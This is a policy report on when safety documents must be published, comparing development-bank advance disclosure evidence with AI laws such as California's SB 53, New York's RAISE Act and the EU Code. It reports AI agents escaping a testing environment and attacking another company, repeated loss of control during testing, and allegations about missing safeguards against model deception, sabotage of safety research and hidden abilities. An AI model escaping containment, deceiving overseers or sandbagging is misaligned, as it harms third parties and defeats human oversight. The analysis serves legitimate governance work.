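In this invented example, a developer tests whether its new model could help someone carry out dangerous biological work. Specialists write 200 questions, and the model answers 62% correctly with its safeguards switched off. Human experts average 58%. The developer has said in advance that a score of 65% would require stronger protections. It then switches the safeguards back on and tries 1,000 times to get around them, succeeding ten times. An outside group repeats part of the testing over two weeks.

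The developer could divide the material like this:

| Material | Public | Vetted experts | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, threshold and human comparison | All | All | All |
| Questions and marking guide | Number of questions and general subject | A sample, in a secure room | All |
| The model's answers | None | Answers to the sampled questions | Random samples, and more on request |
| How testers tried to get the best performance | Short description | Full method | Full method |
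| Attempts that beat the safeguards | Number now; general description after repair | Details relevant to their review | All, before release |
| Outside group's work | Its name, time allowed and main conclusion | Its report | Its report and the access it received |

The regulator's column is close to what the EU Code requires. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the relevant results, an account of how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.

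The public can still check quite a lot. With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 62% is about seven percentage points either way, if the questions are a fair sample of the subject. The true figure could easily be above 65%, so a statistician could object if the developer claimed that the model was clearly below its threshold. Anyone could compare the threshold with the developer's earlier documents to see whether it had changed. The outside group could confirm that it had two weeks and agreed with the conclusion. Readers would also notice that the developer used a question test instead of an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do a task. Belfield considers uplift studies better evidence than automated tests.

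The public can also work out that the safeguard result is less reassuring than it looks. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts is a failure rate of 1%, so if attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer might reply that it would detect and ban such a user, but then it would need to publish some evidence about its monitoring.

The public can't check whether the questions were any good. A published score of 62% could come from questions that any biology student could answer or from questions that stump most professionals. The experts' average score gives some indication of how hard the questions are, but a vetted biologist who reads a sample can learn much more. She can also judge whether the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. But her review would be of little use if her confidentiality agreement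 stopped her from saying publicly that she disagreed with the developer.

The regulator can look for problems in the marking, but five random samples may not reveal them. If the developer had marked one answer in ten wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five contained a marking mistake. With 30 samples, the chance would fall to about 4%. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, but someone there has to ask, and whoever checks the answers has to know enough biology to recognise a wrong one.

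## Evidence on whether earlier publication improves decisions

Earlier publication might make more documents available, get more outsiders to take part, change proposals, or reduce harm from the projects that go ahead. Each effect makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a bank can publish an assessment that nobody reads, or receive 500 comments on a proposed dam and finance it without changes.

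The evidence is strongest for effects on documents and weakest for effects on harm. Most of the large statistical studies use lenders' ratings of finished projects instead of measuring these outcomes directly, because lenders have rated thousands of projects on similar scales.

### Documents and participation

The American voting record is still the clearest evidence that a deadline gets documents published. Objections over late assessments almost disappeared within a few years. There was no control group, but the rule probably caused much of the drop, given how steep it was and how obvious the banks' reason for changing was.

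The evidence on participation mostly concerns people who request documents, not people who comment on proposals. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (Honig, Lall and Parks, American Journal of Political Science, 2023) examines what happened after the Asian Development Bank let people appeal to an independent panel when it refused them information. The average number of requests per year rose almost fortyfold, and the share the bank refused fell by more than 90 percentage points, so it had previously refused nearly all of them. However, the number of requests may have started from only a handful, and the bank introduced the appeals panel as part of a new disclosure policy, so other parts of that policy may explain some of the change.

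The World Bank surveyed people who had asked it for information between 2011 and 2016. Honig and colleagues exclude academics, who responded in disproportionate numbers, and calculate that private individuals and civil society organisations made up 48% of the remaining requesters, governments 11% and the media 5%. In 1996, businesses were the main users of the bank's information centre. A voluntary survey and a visitor log aren't really comparable, but the formal right to ask does seem to have reached people other than contractors.

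### Whether comments change proposals

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on over 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Business comments influenced the final rules, and did so more when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Comments from everyone else had no comparable influence.

Comments can change an official decision, but the people who changed these ones could often afford lawyers and technical staff. Villagers near a proposed dam may not have those resources, so their comments may have less effect. American agencies also have to worry about losing in court, unlike a development bank's board. It is also hard to tell whether comments caused a decision. If an agency already plans to relax a rule and makes this known, businesses will write in to support the change, and their letters will look influential even if they had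 no effect.

For development banks, the evidence consists mainly of individual cases, such as the two road projects that changed after American objections. Researchers could compare an assessment's published draft with the version the board approved, but counting the changes would overstate outsiders' influence, because engineers revise drafts anyway. They would have to trace each change to a comment and check that the bank's own staff hadn't already raised the point.

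### Safeguards, delay and project ratings

Gallagher and Kilby (2018), in *The Political Economy of World Bank Lending*, tested whether the World Bank's environmental and social safeguards delay projects and whether they improve the results. Safeguards are all the bank's protective requirements, including assessment, consultation, publication and measures to reduce harm. Of the 9,186 investment projects in the main sample, which the bank approved between 1990 and 2018, 61% had safeguards. These projects were in Categories A, B and F. Category F covers loans that a local bank or fund passes on to smaller projects.

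The World Bank publishes the date on which its board approves a project but not the date on which staff start work. Since 1994, staff have taken project numbers from a single sequence, usually when they begin charging time to a project, so a project's number gives a rough starting date. Gallagher and Kilby used these numbers to estimate the time from start to approval for 7,023 projects approved from 1994 to 2016, allowing for differences in loan size, region, sector and type of loan.

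A typical project took 293 days to prepare without safeguards and 416 days with them. The extra time was 194 days for Category A projects and 116 days for the others. The overall difference of about 120 days covers all the additional preparation work, not just disclosure, although it is close to the length of the American disclosure period.

After approval, projects with safeguards also took 1.9 months longer to pay out half of the loan and 2.6 months longer to pay out three-quarters. The result for half of the loan disappeared when Gallagher and Kilby controlled for several measures of the borrower's political importance at once.

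The bank's operations staff rate projects at completion. Among 3,634 projects rated before 2015, staff called 74% satisfactory. The chance of a satisfactory rating was 3.75 percentage points lower for projects with safeguards.

This pattern changed in evaluations from 2015 onwards, though it isn't clear by how much. In their introduction, Gallagher and Kilby write that projects in Categories B and F have since been somewhat more likely to get a satisfactory rating. But in their results section, they report only that adding 689 projects rated from 2015 to 2017 almost halves the difference, which is then no longer statistically significant.

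By a rough weighted average, the newly added projects with safeguards would have had to do about seven points better than those without to reduce the overall difference from 3.75 points to about two. A swing of 11 points in so short a time is hard to attribute to better safeguards, especially since the bank had approved most of these projects years earlier. Gallagher and Kilby found no similar break when they grouped projects by year of approval, and suggest that the bank may have changed how it evaluates projects with safeguards.

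### Risky projects and misleading comparisons

The bank applies safeguards to projects that look risky, and risky projects are often harder to carry out, so worse results on those projects would not show that the safeguards caused them.

Suppose a bank finances 100 new roads through forests and 100 repaving jobs that cost about the same. Repaving needs no assessment and succeeds 75% of the time. The new roads are assessed, which raises their success rate from 60% to 68%. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that projects with safeguards succeed seven percentage points less often, even though the assessments helped. Controlling for sector and loan size, as Gallagher and Kilby did, wouldn't remove this error, because both groups are transport projects of similar cost.

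Gallagher and Kilby also found that when a country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, the probability that its project would have safeguards fell from 61% to 53%. They estimate that 50 to 60 projects avoided Category B this way. Politics, rather than low risk, probably kept these projects out of the category, so they might offer a fairer comparison by showing how moderately risky projects turn out without safeguards.

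But 50 or 60 projects are too few to reveal a modest effect, and nobody can identify exactly which projects they were. Security Council members also got other favours. Their projects were 7.3 percentage points more likely to be rated satisfactory if the country was on the council when staff rated them. Gallagher and Kilby attribute this to bias, because being on the council when the bank approved the project had no such effect.

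The ratings are also a poor measure of harm because they mainly reflect how far a project achieved its own objectives. A dam that delivers the promised electricity can get a satisfactory rating after ruining a fishery, if protecting the fishery was never an objective. Moving the dam to spare a village may lower the project's rating because the work finishes late. If public objections stop a terrible project before approval, it never gets a rating, so the data omit one of the greatest possible benefits of disclosure.

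Even a perfect comparison of projects with and without safeguards would measure only the effect of the safeguards as a whole. The same result could arise if the disclosure period helped but duplicated studies wasted time, or if careful design work helped and the disclosure period did nothing. A bank therefore couldn't use such a comparison to decide whether to publish for 60 days or 120.

### What happens when preparation is rushed

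Kilby had earlier found that projects with longer preparation tend to get better ratings, which seems to conflict with the later result. He had to deal with the same selection problem, because staff spend longer on projects that they expect to go badly. In 1998 Deininger and colleagues had found that World Bank staff spent more weeks on average preparing projects that later turned out unsatisfactory.

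*Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes* (Kilby, 2014) gets around this by using differences in preparation time that came from international politics. A government's votes at the United Nations may affect how quickly the World Bank approves a loan for its irrigation project, but they have little to do with how well the project is designed.

He first estimated how much political importance shortened preparation. Preparation was 183 days shorter if a government's votes were one standard deviation closer to the American position on questions the US State Department considered important. A temporary seat on the Security Council shortened it by 175 days, and a current or recent seat on the World Bank's board by 157 days.

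Kilby then calculated how long each of 4,147 projects would have taken to prepare if political ties had been the only difference between them. The bank approved these projects between 1986 and 2008, and evaluators rated 72.5% of them satisfactory. Projects with longer predicted preparation were significantly more likely to get a satisfactory rating. This held when he compared projects in the same country, and the effect was larger in countries with debt problems. Kilby's 2015 version in the Journal of Development Economics reports the same main finding.

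The method requires that politics affect a project's rating only through preparation time. This may not hold, because a bank eager to please a government might also accept a weaker project. Kilby tested this by adding the political variables to the analysis alongside preparation time. They had no significant effect of their own, while preparation time still did. This is somewhat reassuring, but Kilby acknowledges that the test depends on the mathematical form of his model, since he had calculated preparation time from those same variables.

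His two results can both be right, because the later study compares projects that needed safeguards with projects that mostly didn't, while the earlier one compares hurried projects with unhurried ones. The earlier study is some evidence that time spent before approval isn't simply wasted. But it is weak evidence about waiting periods, because preparation includes design work and negotiation. Engineers who spend 60 more days on a flood study may find a mistake, but if they publish the finished study and wait 60 days, the mistake will remain unless someone outside the project notices it.

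### The right to appeal

Honig and colleagues come closer to testing openness itself. They collected ratings for 20,686 aid projects that 12 agencies financed in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016. Over that period, most of the agencies adopted a policy, or became subject to a law, that let the public request information. By 2016, nine of the 12 also had an independent process for appealing refusals.

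The study compares changes in project ratings at agencies that made these reforms with changes at agencies that hadn't yet made them. The right to request information was associated with a rise of 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A policy with independent appeals was associated with a rise of 0.29, enough to move a project from the middle of the rankings to almost the 60th percentile.

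Successful appeals can't have repaired many projects directly, because most came too late. The World Bank decided 71 appeals between 2010 and the middle of 2019, and only ten of the final decisions came before the project was complete. Honig and colleagues think officials mainly take more care because they expect questions later.

One account describes an activist in the Turkish city of Bartın who asked the World Bank in 2011 about a disaster recovery project. The bank refused her request, and she lost both appeals because the information didn't exist in its records. Even so, staff in Ankara had to translate and scan many documents for their colleagues in Washington. One of them recalled that they "were all frightened" and said the experience had made the office more careful.

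The World Bank's budget records fit this explanation. After people in a country had used the appeals process, the bank spent a larger share of project budgets there on preparation and supervision, and project ratings improved. The effects were larger after successful appeals. The association between appeals processes and better ratings was stronger in countries with active civic groups and a free press. In the countries with the strongest rule of law and control of corruption, it was close to zero, perhaps because other people were already checking the projects.

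The main result depends on reforms at nine agencies, so the sample of 20,000 projects is less informative than it sounds. Four development banks introduced their appeals processes between 2010 and 2012, so anything else they changed in those years could look like an effect of appeals. Honig and colleagues tested one such change, a general presumption in favour of disclosure, and found no similar improvement. Their main result also held when they left out the World Bank, which accounts for about half of the projects.

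An advance-disclosure rule requires publication before a board votes, whereas people often use a right to request documents long after the vote. The study is good evidence for giving readers an independent body to complain to when a bank withholds something. It doesn't show that readers with such a right would do better with 120 days of advance disclosure than with 60.

Experiments on transparency elsewhere have had mixed results. Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, reviewed 16 experimental evaluations of transparency and accountability measures and concluded that they were more likely to succeed where people could organise easily, politicians didn't resist and few steps separated a complaint from a remedy. A large dam does badly on all three counts. Villagers may be scattered along a river, the ministry usually wants the project, and a complaint may have to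 pass through a consultant, the borrower and the bank's staff before it reaches the board.

### Projects that banks never finance

Safeguards can also influence which projects a bank considers. Gallagher and Kilby describe work by Mark Buntaine, who found that ADB had become more alert to risks to its reputation and had used safeguards to avoid the kinds of projects that had gone badly before. He also found that safeguards with accountability mechanisms led to fewer environmentally risky projects at the World Bank. If so, the threat of complaints may have much of its effect before there is any assessment to publish.

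Borrowers may stay away too. According to Gallagher and Kilby, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reported in 2010 that 38% of project leaders, 55% of environmental specialists and 72% of social specialists had met clients who wanted to avoid all or part of a project because of safeguard policies. These figures don't show how often this happened, since someone who met one such client in ten years would count the same as someone who met one every month.

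Gallagher and Kilby also cite an estimate that clients avoided 60% of large projects in Latin America because of safeguards. The estimate came from a survey of just over 100 people, so it is probably better treated as an impression than as a count of cancelled projects.

A bank can make fewer risky loans without reducing harm. If a government abandons a dam, the valley isn't flooded. But if it borrows from a lender with weaker rules, the same dam is built with less scrutiny, even though the first bank's record looks better. A researcher would have to follow the projects that left the bank's portfolio to distinguish these cases, and the evaluation, as Gallagher and Kilby report it, doesn't do that.

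### Harm on the ground

Some researchers looked for physical damage instead of relying on ratings. *Local Impacts of World Bank Development Projects Near Sites of Conservation Significance* compares important bird and biodiversity areas next to World Bank projects with similar areas farther away. The two groups lost trees at similar rates and had similar results in field monitoring.

The researchers found this encouraging because 89% of the World Bank projects near these sites were in Category A or B, and so came under the Bank's strictest safeguards. But they caution that their method could have missed both good and bad effects. The study also has no comparison group of similar projects without safeguards, so it can't show that safeguards prevented any damage. Most of the projects might have done little harm to the sites anyway.

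According to Gallagher and Kilby, Rebecca Ray found in 2018 that development bank projects in the Andean Amazon were associated with less deforestation when they had safeguards than when they didn't. This is probably the best evidence here that safeguards reduce harm. But it concerns the whole package of safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of earlier publication. Banks with strong safeguards may also choose less destructive projects or lend to governments that protect forests better. And tree cover doesn't measure much of what people along a river would worry about, such as water quality or whether displaced families got land as good as what they lost.

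### The missing test of the number of days

None of these studies isolates the effect of the disclosure period, and no other study appears to. Humphrey (2015), whom Gallagher and Kilby quote, interviewed over 100 people at development banks and listed compulsory disclosure and comment periods among the requirements that delay projects. The extra time may do little to improve decisions if nobody uses it, as when the US Treasury began most of its reviews one to three weeks before a vote.

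If the Asian Development Bank (ADB) had cut its disclosure period from 120 days to 60, as it once proposed, researchers might have tested the effect by comparing projects that entered its pipeline just before and just after the change. But the rest of its safeguard policy was changing at the same time, so the effect of the shorter period would have been hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

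A randomised trial would be more convincing. A bank could finish each assessment on 1 March and hold the vote on 29 June. It would publish a random half of the assessments on 1 March and the rest on 30 April. Outsiders would have 120 days to review the first group and 60 to review the second, while the bank's own staff would have the same time for both. The documents would need to follow the same standards for content and translation, or the researchers might mistake the effect of a better document for the effect of more time.

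Reviewers who didn't know which group a project was in could then count the useful comments and trace any changes that resulted. Years later, independent inspectors could check the river and interview the families who had moved. Campaign groups might put their few technical experts on the projects that allowed more time. The other projects would then get less scrutiny than usual, making the benefit of the longer period look too large. Assigning whole countries to one period or the other might reduce this problem, but the trial would have to be even bigger.

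The trial would have to be large. If 74% of projects with 60 days of advance publication got a satisfactory rating and 79% of those with 120 days did, researchers would need roughly 1,100 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gallagher and Kilby count only 826 Category A projects at the World Bank from 1990 to June 2018. A trial measuring changes to proposals could be smaller if the longer period had a larger effect on them. For example, if it raised the share of projects with an important change from 20% to 35%, about 135 projects per group would be enough. At the World Bank's past rate of about 29 Category A projects a year, that would still take more than nine years, so several banks would probably have to run the trial together.

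## What current law requires before a frontier AI model is released

No law in force appears to require a developer to publish a safety document a fixed number of days before it releases a frontier model. California and the European Union require safety documents, and New York will from January 2027. These laws specify what triggers the requirement and the penalty for breaking it, but a developer can publish on the day of release and still comply.

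### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. The main safety duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

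Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new model. The basic version gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A safety researcher would learn very little from it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

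The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to many people one at a time falls outside the definition, so the developer can leave its tests for that out of the report.

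The report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment. The law firm Latham & Watkins includes both options in its summary. But the National Law Review client alert *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says only that a large developer must publish "before deploying", which makes the law sound stricter than it is.

Requiring publication "before" release wouldn't help readers much unless the law also set a minimum number of days. An older California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system available to the public, but a developer who posted it five minutes earlier would comply. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that law, calling it an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues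 California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI objected to revealing the data at all, so the timing didn't matter to its case.

SB 53 probably allows same-day publication because the leading developers already worked that way. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, said it had already been releasing system cards when it launched new models and that SB 53 made this kind of transparency mandatory. It saw the main benefit as stopping companies from quietly abandoning the practice as models became more capable or competition grew. That is a real benefit, but making an existing practice mandatory also leaves the timing of publication unchanged.

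A developer legally deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Suppose a developer gives a model to ten companies in March and to everyone else in May. The report is due in May if the ten companies are mainly testing the model, but in March if they are using it in their ordinary business. With a March report, the public has two months to read it before the wider release.

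A staged release can therefore create a disclosure period by accident. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow for capability assessments, when SB 53 required a report would have depended on what those partners mainly used the model for.

The law also covers "substantially modified" versions of a model but doesn't define the phrase. A large developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. A developer could set a high threshold and release a series of improvements under one old report. Bank staff had a similar power when they chose the risk category that determined how much work a project needed. But an AI developer has to publish its test, so outsiders can challenge it.

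A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so the public may not learn of the change until after a release. If the developer weakened its framework on 1 March and released a model under the new version on 10 March, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change. People reading the model's report on release day might be comparing it with rules the developer had already dropped.

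A company doesn't have to publish a report when it deploys a new model internally, so it can use the model to write code or run experiments for months without the public knowing. Large developers do send the state confidential summaries, through a channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. Officials might learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before its release, but the summaries are usually due every quarter, regardless of the release date. If a company sent a summary on 1 January, began using a model on 10 January and released it on 20 March, the next summary might not be due until April.

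A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, makes a forbidden false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, so a single fine would be a weak reason to postpone a valuable release. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them or state a fine for failing to do so. The clause also gives nobody a direct way to hold back a release until the report is published.

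Employees may be better placed than the public to stop a misleading report in time. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report the company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. They can sue over retaliation themselves. An employee who saw a false claim in a draft system card could raise it before release, but would take on considerable personal risk, and the Attorney General would have to act within days.

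### Complaints and lawsuits in California

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Fortune, 2026).

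OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had released with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote in that report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cybersecurity risk and the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

OpenAI published its clarification at the same time as the model, even though the model's release depended on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before releasing the model. Two weeks of public notice would have let the group raise its objection, and the Attorney General ask about it, while OpenAI could still add safeguards before the release, though it wouldn't have settled who was right. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty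 action over the release appears to have followed.

The state's largest action so far followed a different event in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

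The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain its models. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

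SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on the models in this case because it was testing them internally. The law does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company's servers might not meet any of these conditions.

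Other parts of SB 53 fit better, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework or misleading people about it. The state may have preferred the older laws because of their remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine, while the state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The state requests a smaller fine per violation, $2,500 from each defendant. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum SB 53 penalty for a single violation. If the court also counted misleading statements to customers, the total might be far larger.

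OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

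The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, which described selected incidents only in general terms. If that is accurate, an official with legal power to demand documents still struggled to get them months after the event. A regulator checking a system card during a 30-day period would need the evidence much faster.

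Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing continued harm. The nonprofits couldn't have sued for SB 53's penalty. Even under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the conduct it challenges. A group that complained only of receiving a system card too late would probably find that hard to show.

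Elsewhere, states have relied on ordinary consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that OpenAI used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Such cases could make companies more careful about what they claim in a system card, but they don't give anyone a right to see the card earlier.

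### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the public report on a new model is due no later than deployment, so New York will also require no waiting period between publication and deployment.

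The New York law is stricter than SB 53 after a model is released. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The state's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The higher fine for repeated violations would help enforce a publication deadline, because a company that releases several models a year might otherwise treat fines for late publication as a minor expense.

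Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. OpenAI claims that the Illinois, New York and California measures share common requirements (quoted in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

An annual audit isn't timed to releases, so a model released a month after one audit could be in use for 11 months before the next. Khan also criticises OpenAI's proposal for a similar national audit, because checking whether a company followed its own framework doesn't test whether its public report was complete. The prospect of an audit may still improve the report, much as World Bank staff seem to have taken more care once people could appeal against their refusals.

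### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that its model will reach it. This usually happens during training, so the notice will often arrive before release. But it goes to the Commission, concerns the model's status under the act, and doesn't have to include a finished safety assessment.

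Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office its full model report by the time it places the model on the market. The Code allows up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and immediately provides an interim report. For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March, so even the regulator might not see the complete evidence until customers had been using the model for three weeks.

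The act also requires developers to publish a summary of the training content by the time the model goes on the market. The Code doesn't set a period before release for the public to read the summary of the model report.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the penalties are much heavier than California's. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

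These sanctions enforce the act, not the Code, so a company that sends its model report late hasn't necessarily broken the act, though it loses an easy way to show that it complied. The threat of such a large fine still makes the AI Office's private questions hard to ignore, and a developer might well share a draft early. Europe would then get some advance review in practice, but only the AI Office would see the draft.

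### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements. In early June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, whose approach Khan calls "voluntary preclearance". Companies may agree to let officials examine a model before release, as some already do with the government's testing body, CAISI, but the public receives no documents.

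On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with Trump at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

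OpenAI published a more detailed proposal on 2 June, in a blueprint for federal law. It would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models but would not let CAISI block a release. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded to them.

This last duty could come close to advance disclosure, because the public would get an outside body's findings and a written answer to them. Under the US development-bank rule, readers get only the borrower's or the bank's own assessment. But the blueprint doesn't say when the developer must publish. If it published the findings on the day it released the model, independent researchers would have no time to object before the release.

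Khan objects more broadly that the plan depends on things that don't exist yet. CAISI would need agreed ways to measure risks such as loss of control, and the blueprint never defines the "severe risk" on which several duties depend. The developer would write the transparency report and decide what to leave out. Khan thinks a workable law would need to specify what the report must contain, how often and where the developer must file it, and who settles disputes over redactions.

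She also worries about the provision that lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, because the safeguard would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension as one alternative. Her criticism is strongest for risks of mass harm, because making a company pay afterwards wouldn't undo the damage. But she accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to let a single government body decide what anyone may release.

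The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, came out at about the same time. According to Khan, it includes incident reporting and implies funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. She expects expert salaries to strain that budget more than computing costs, because CAISI would compete for staff with the companies it evaluates. A shortage of expert staff would also affect any rule requiring officials to read a company's report within a fixed number of days.

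Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on blocking a release. In October 2026 it gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require covered developers to test their models and publish reports on new ones. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models and have to tell the department within 72 hours about an "imminent enumerated risk".

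Under this bill, the government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson says the proposal lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

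Published accounts of the bill describe no waiting period, and without one the power to block a release could be hard to use in time. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem on Monday and the developer plans to release the model on Wednesday. The evaluator could meet the 72-hour deadline by reporting the problem on Thursday morning, after customers already had the model. Even if the evaluator called the department on Monday afternoon, government lawyers would have less than two days to understand the evidence and convince a judge. The judge could halt the model later, but that would help little if the developer had let people download it.

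Anthropic's earlier outline for a federal law called for developers to publish system cards "at deployment", which is the same timing as SB 53.

Federal law could also end state requirements that developers publish safety documents. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, though an order can't repeal a state statute by itself. Under both OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's bill, Congress would override at least some state rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

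Khan worries that Congress might override the state laws before CAISI is ready. Developers could then lose their existing duty to publish on release day while the federal system meant to replace it is still years away. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones take effect.

### Days of public notice

The table shows the position in December 2026. "None reported" means that published descriptions of the measure mention no fixed period.

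| Law or proposal | What the public gets | What officials get | Days of public notice before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | 0 |
| California training-data law | Documentation about training data | The same public documentation | "Before" release, with no number |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and model report | Incident reports within 72 hours | 0 |
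| Illinois SB 315 | Requirements similar to those of the other two states, according to OpenAI | Independent audits of developers from 2028 | None reported |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; summary of the model report where necessary | Early notice that a model is covered; full model report by release, or up to 15 business days later | 0 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No public document reported | Voluntary access before release | None reported |
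| White House accord of September 2026 | Statement of principles | Voluntary commitments | None reported |
| OpenAI blueprint | Transparency report; CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Evaluation before release | No number |
| Great American AI Act draft | No model report described | Incident reports | None reported |
| Anthropic draft bill | Reports on new models | Evaluators' alerts within 72 hours | None reported |

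## How early AI developers publish their safety documents

Most leading AI developers now publish a system card on the day they release a model, largely because of a 2023 promise by leading companies to the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. None of the twelve releases in the table below had a document published in advance. Eight had one on the first day, three got one between three and six weeks later, and one came without any.

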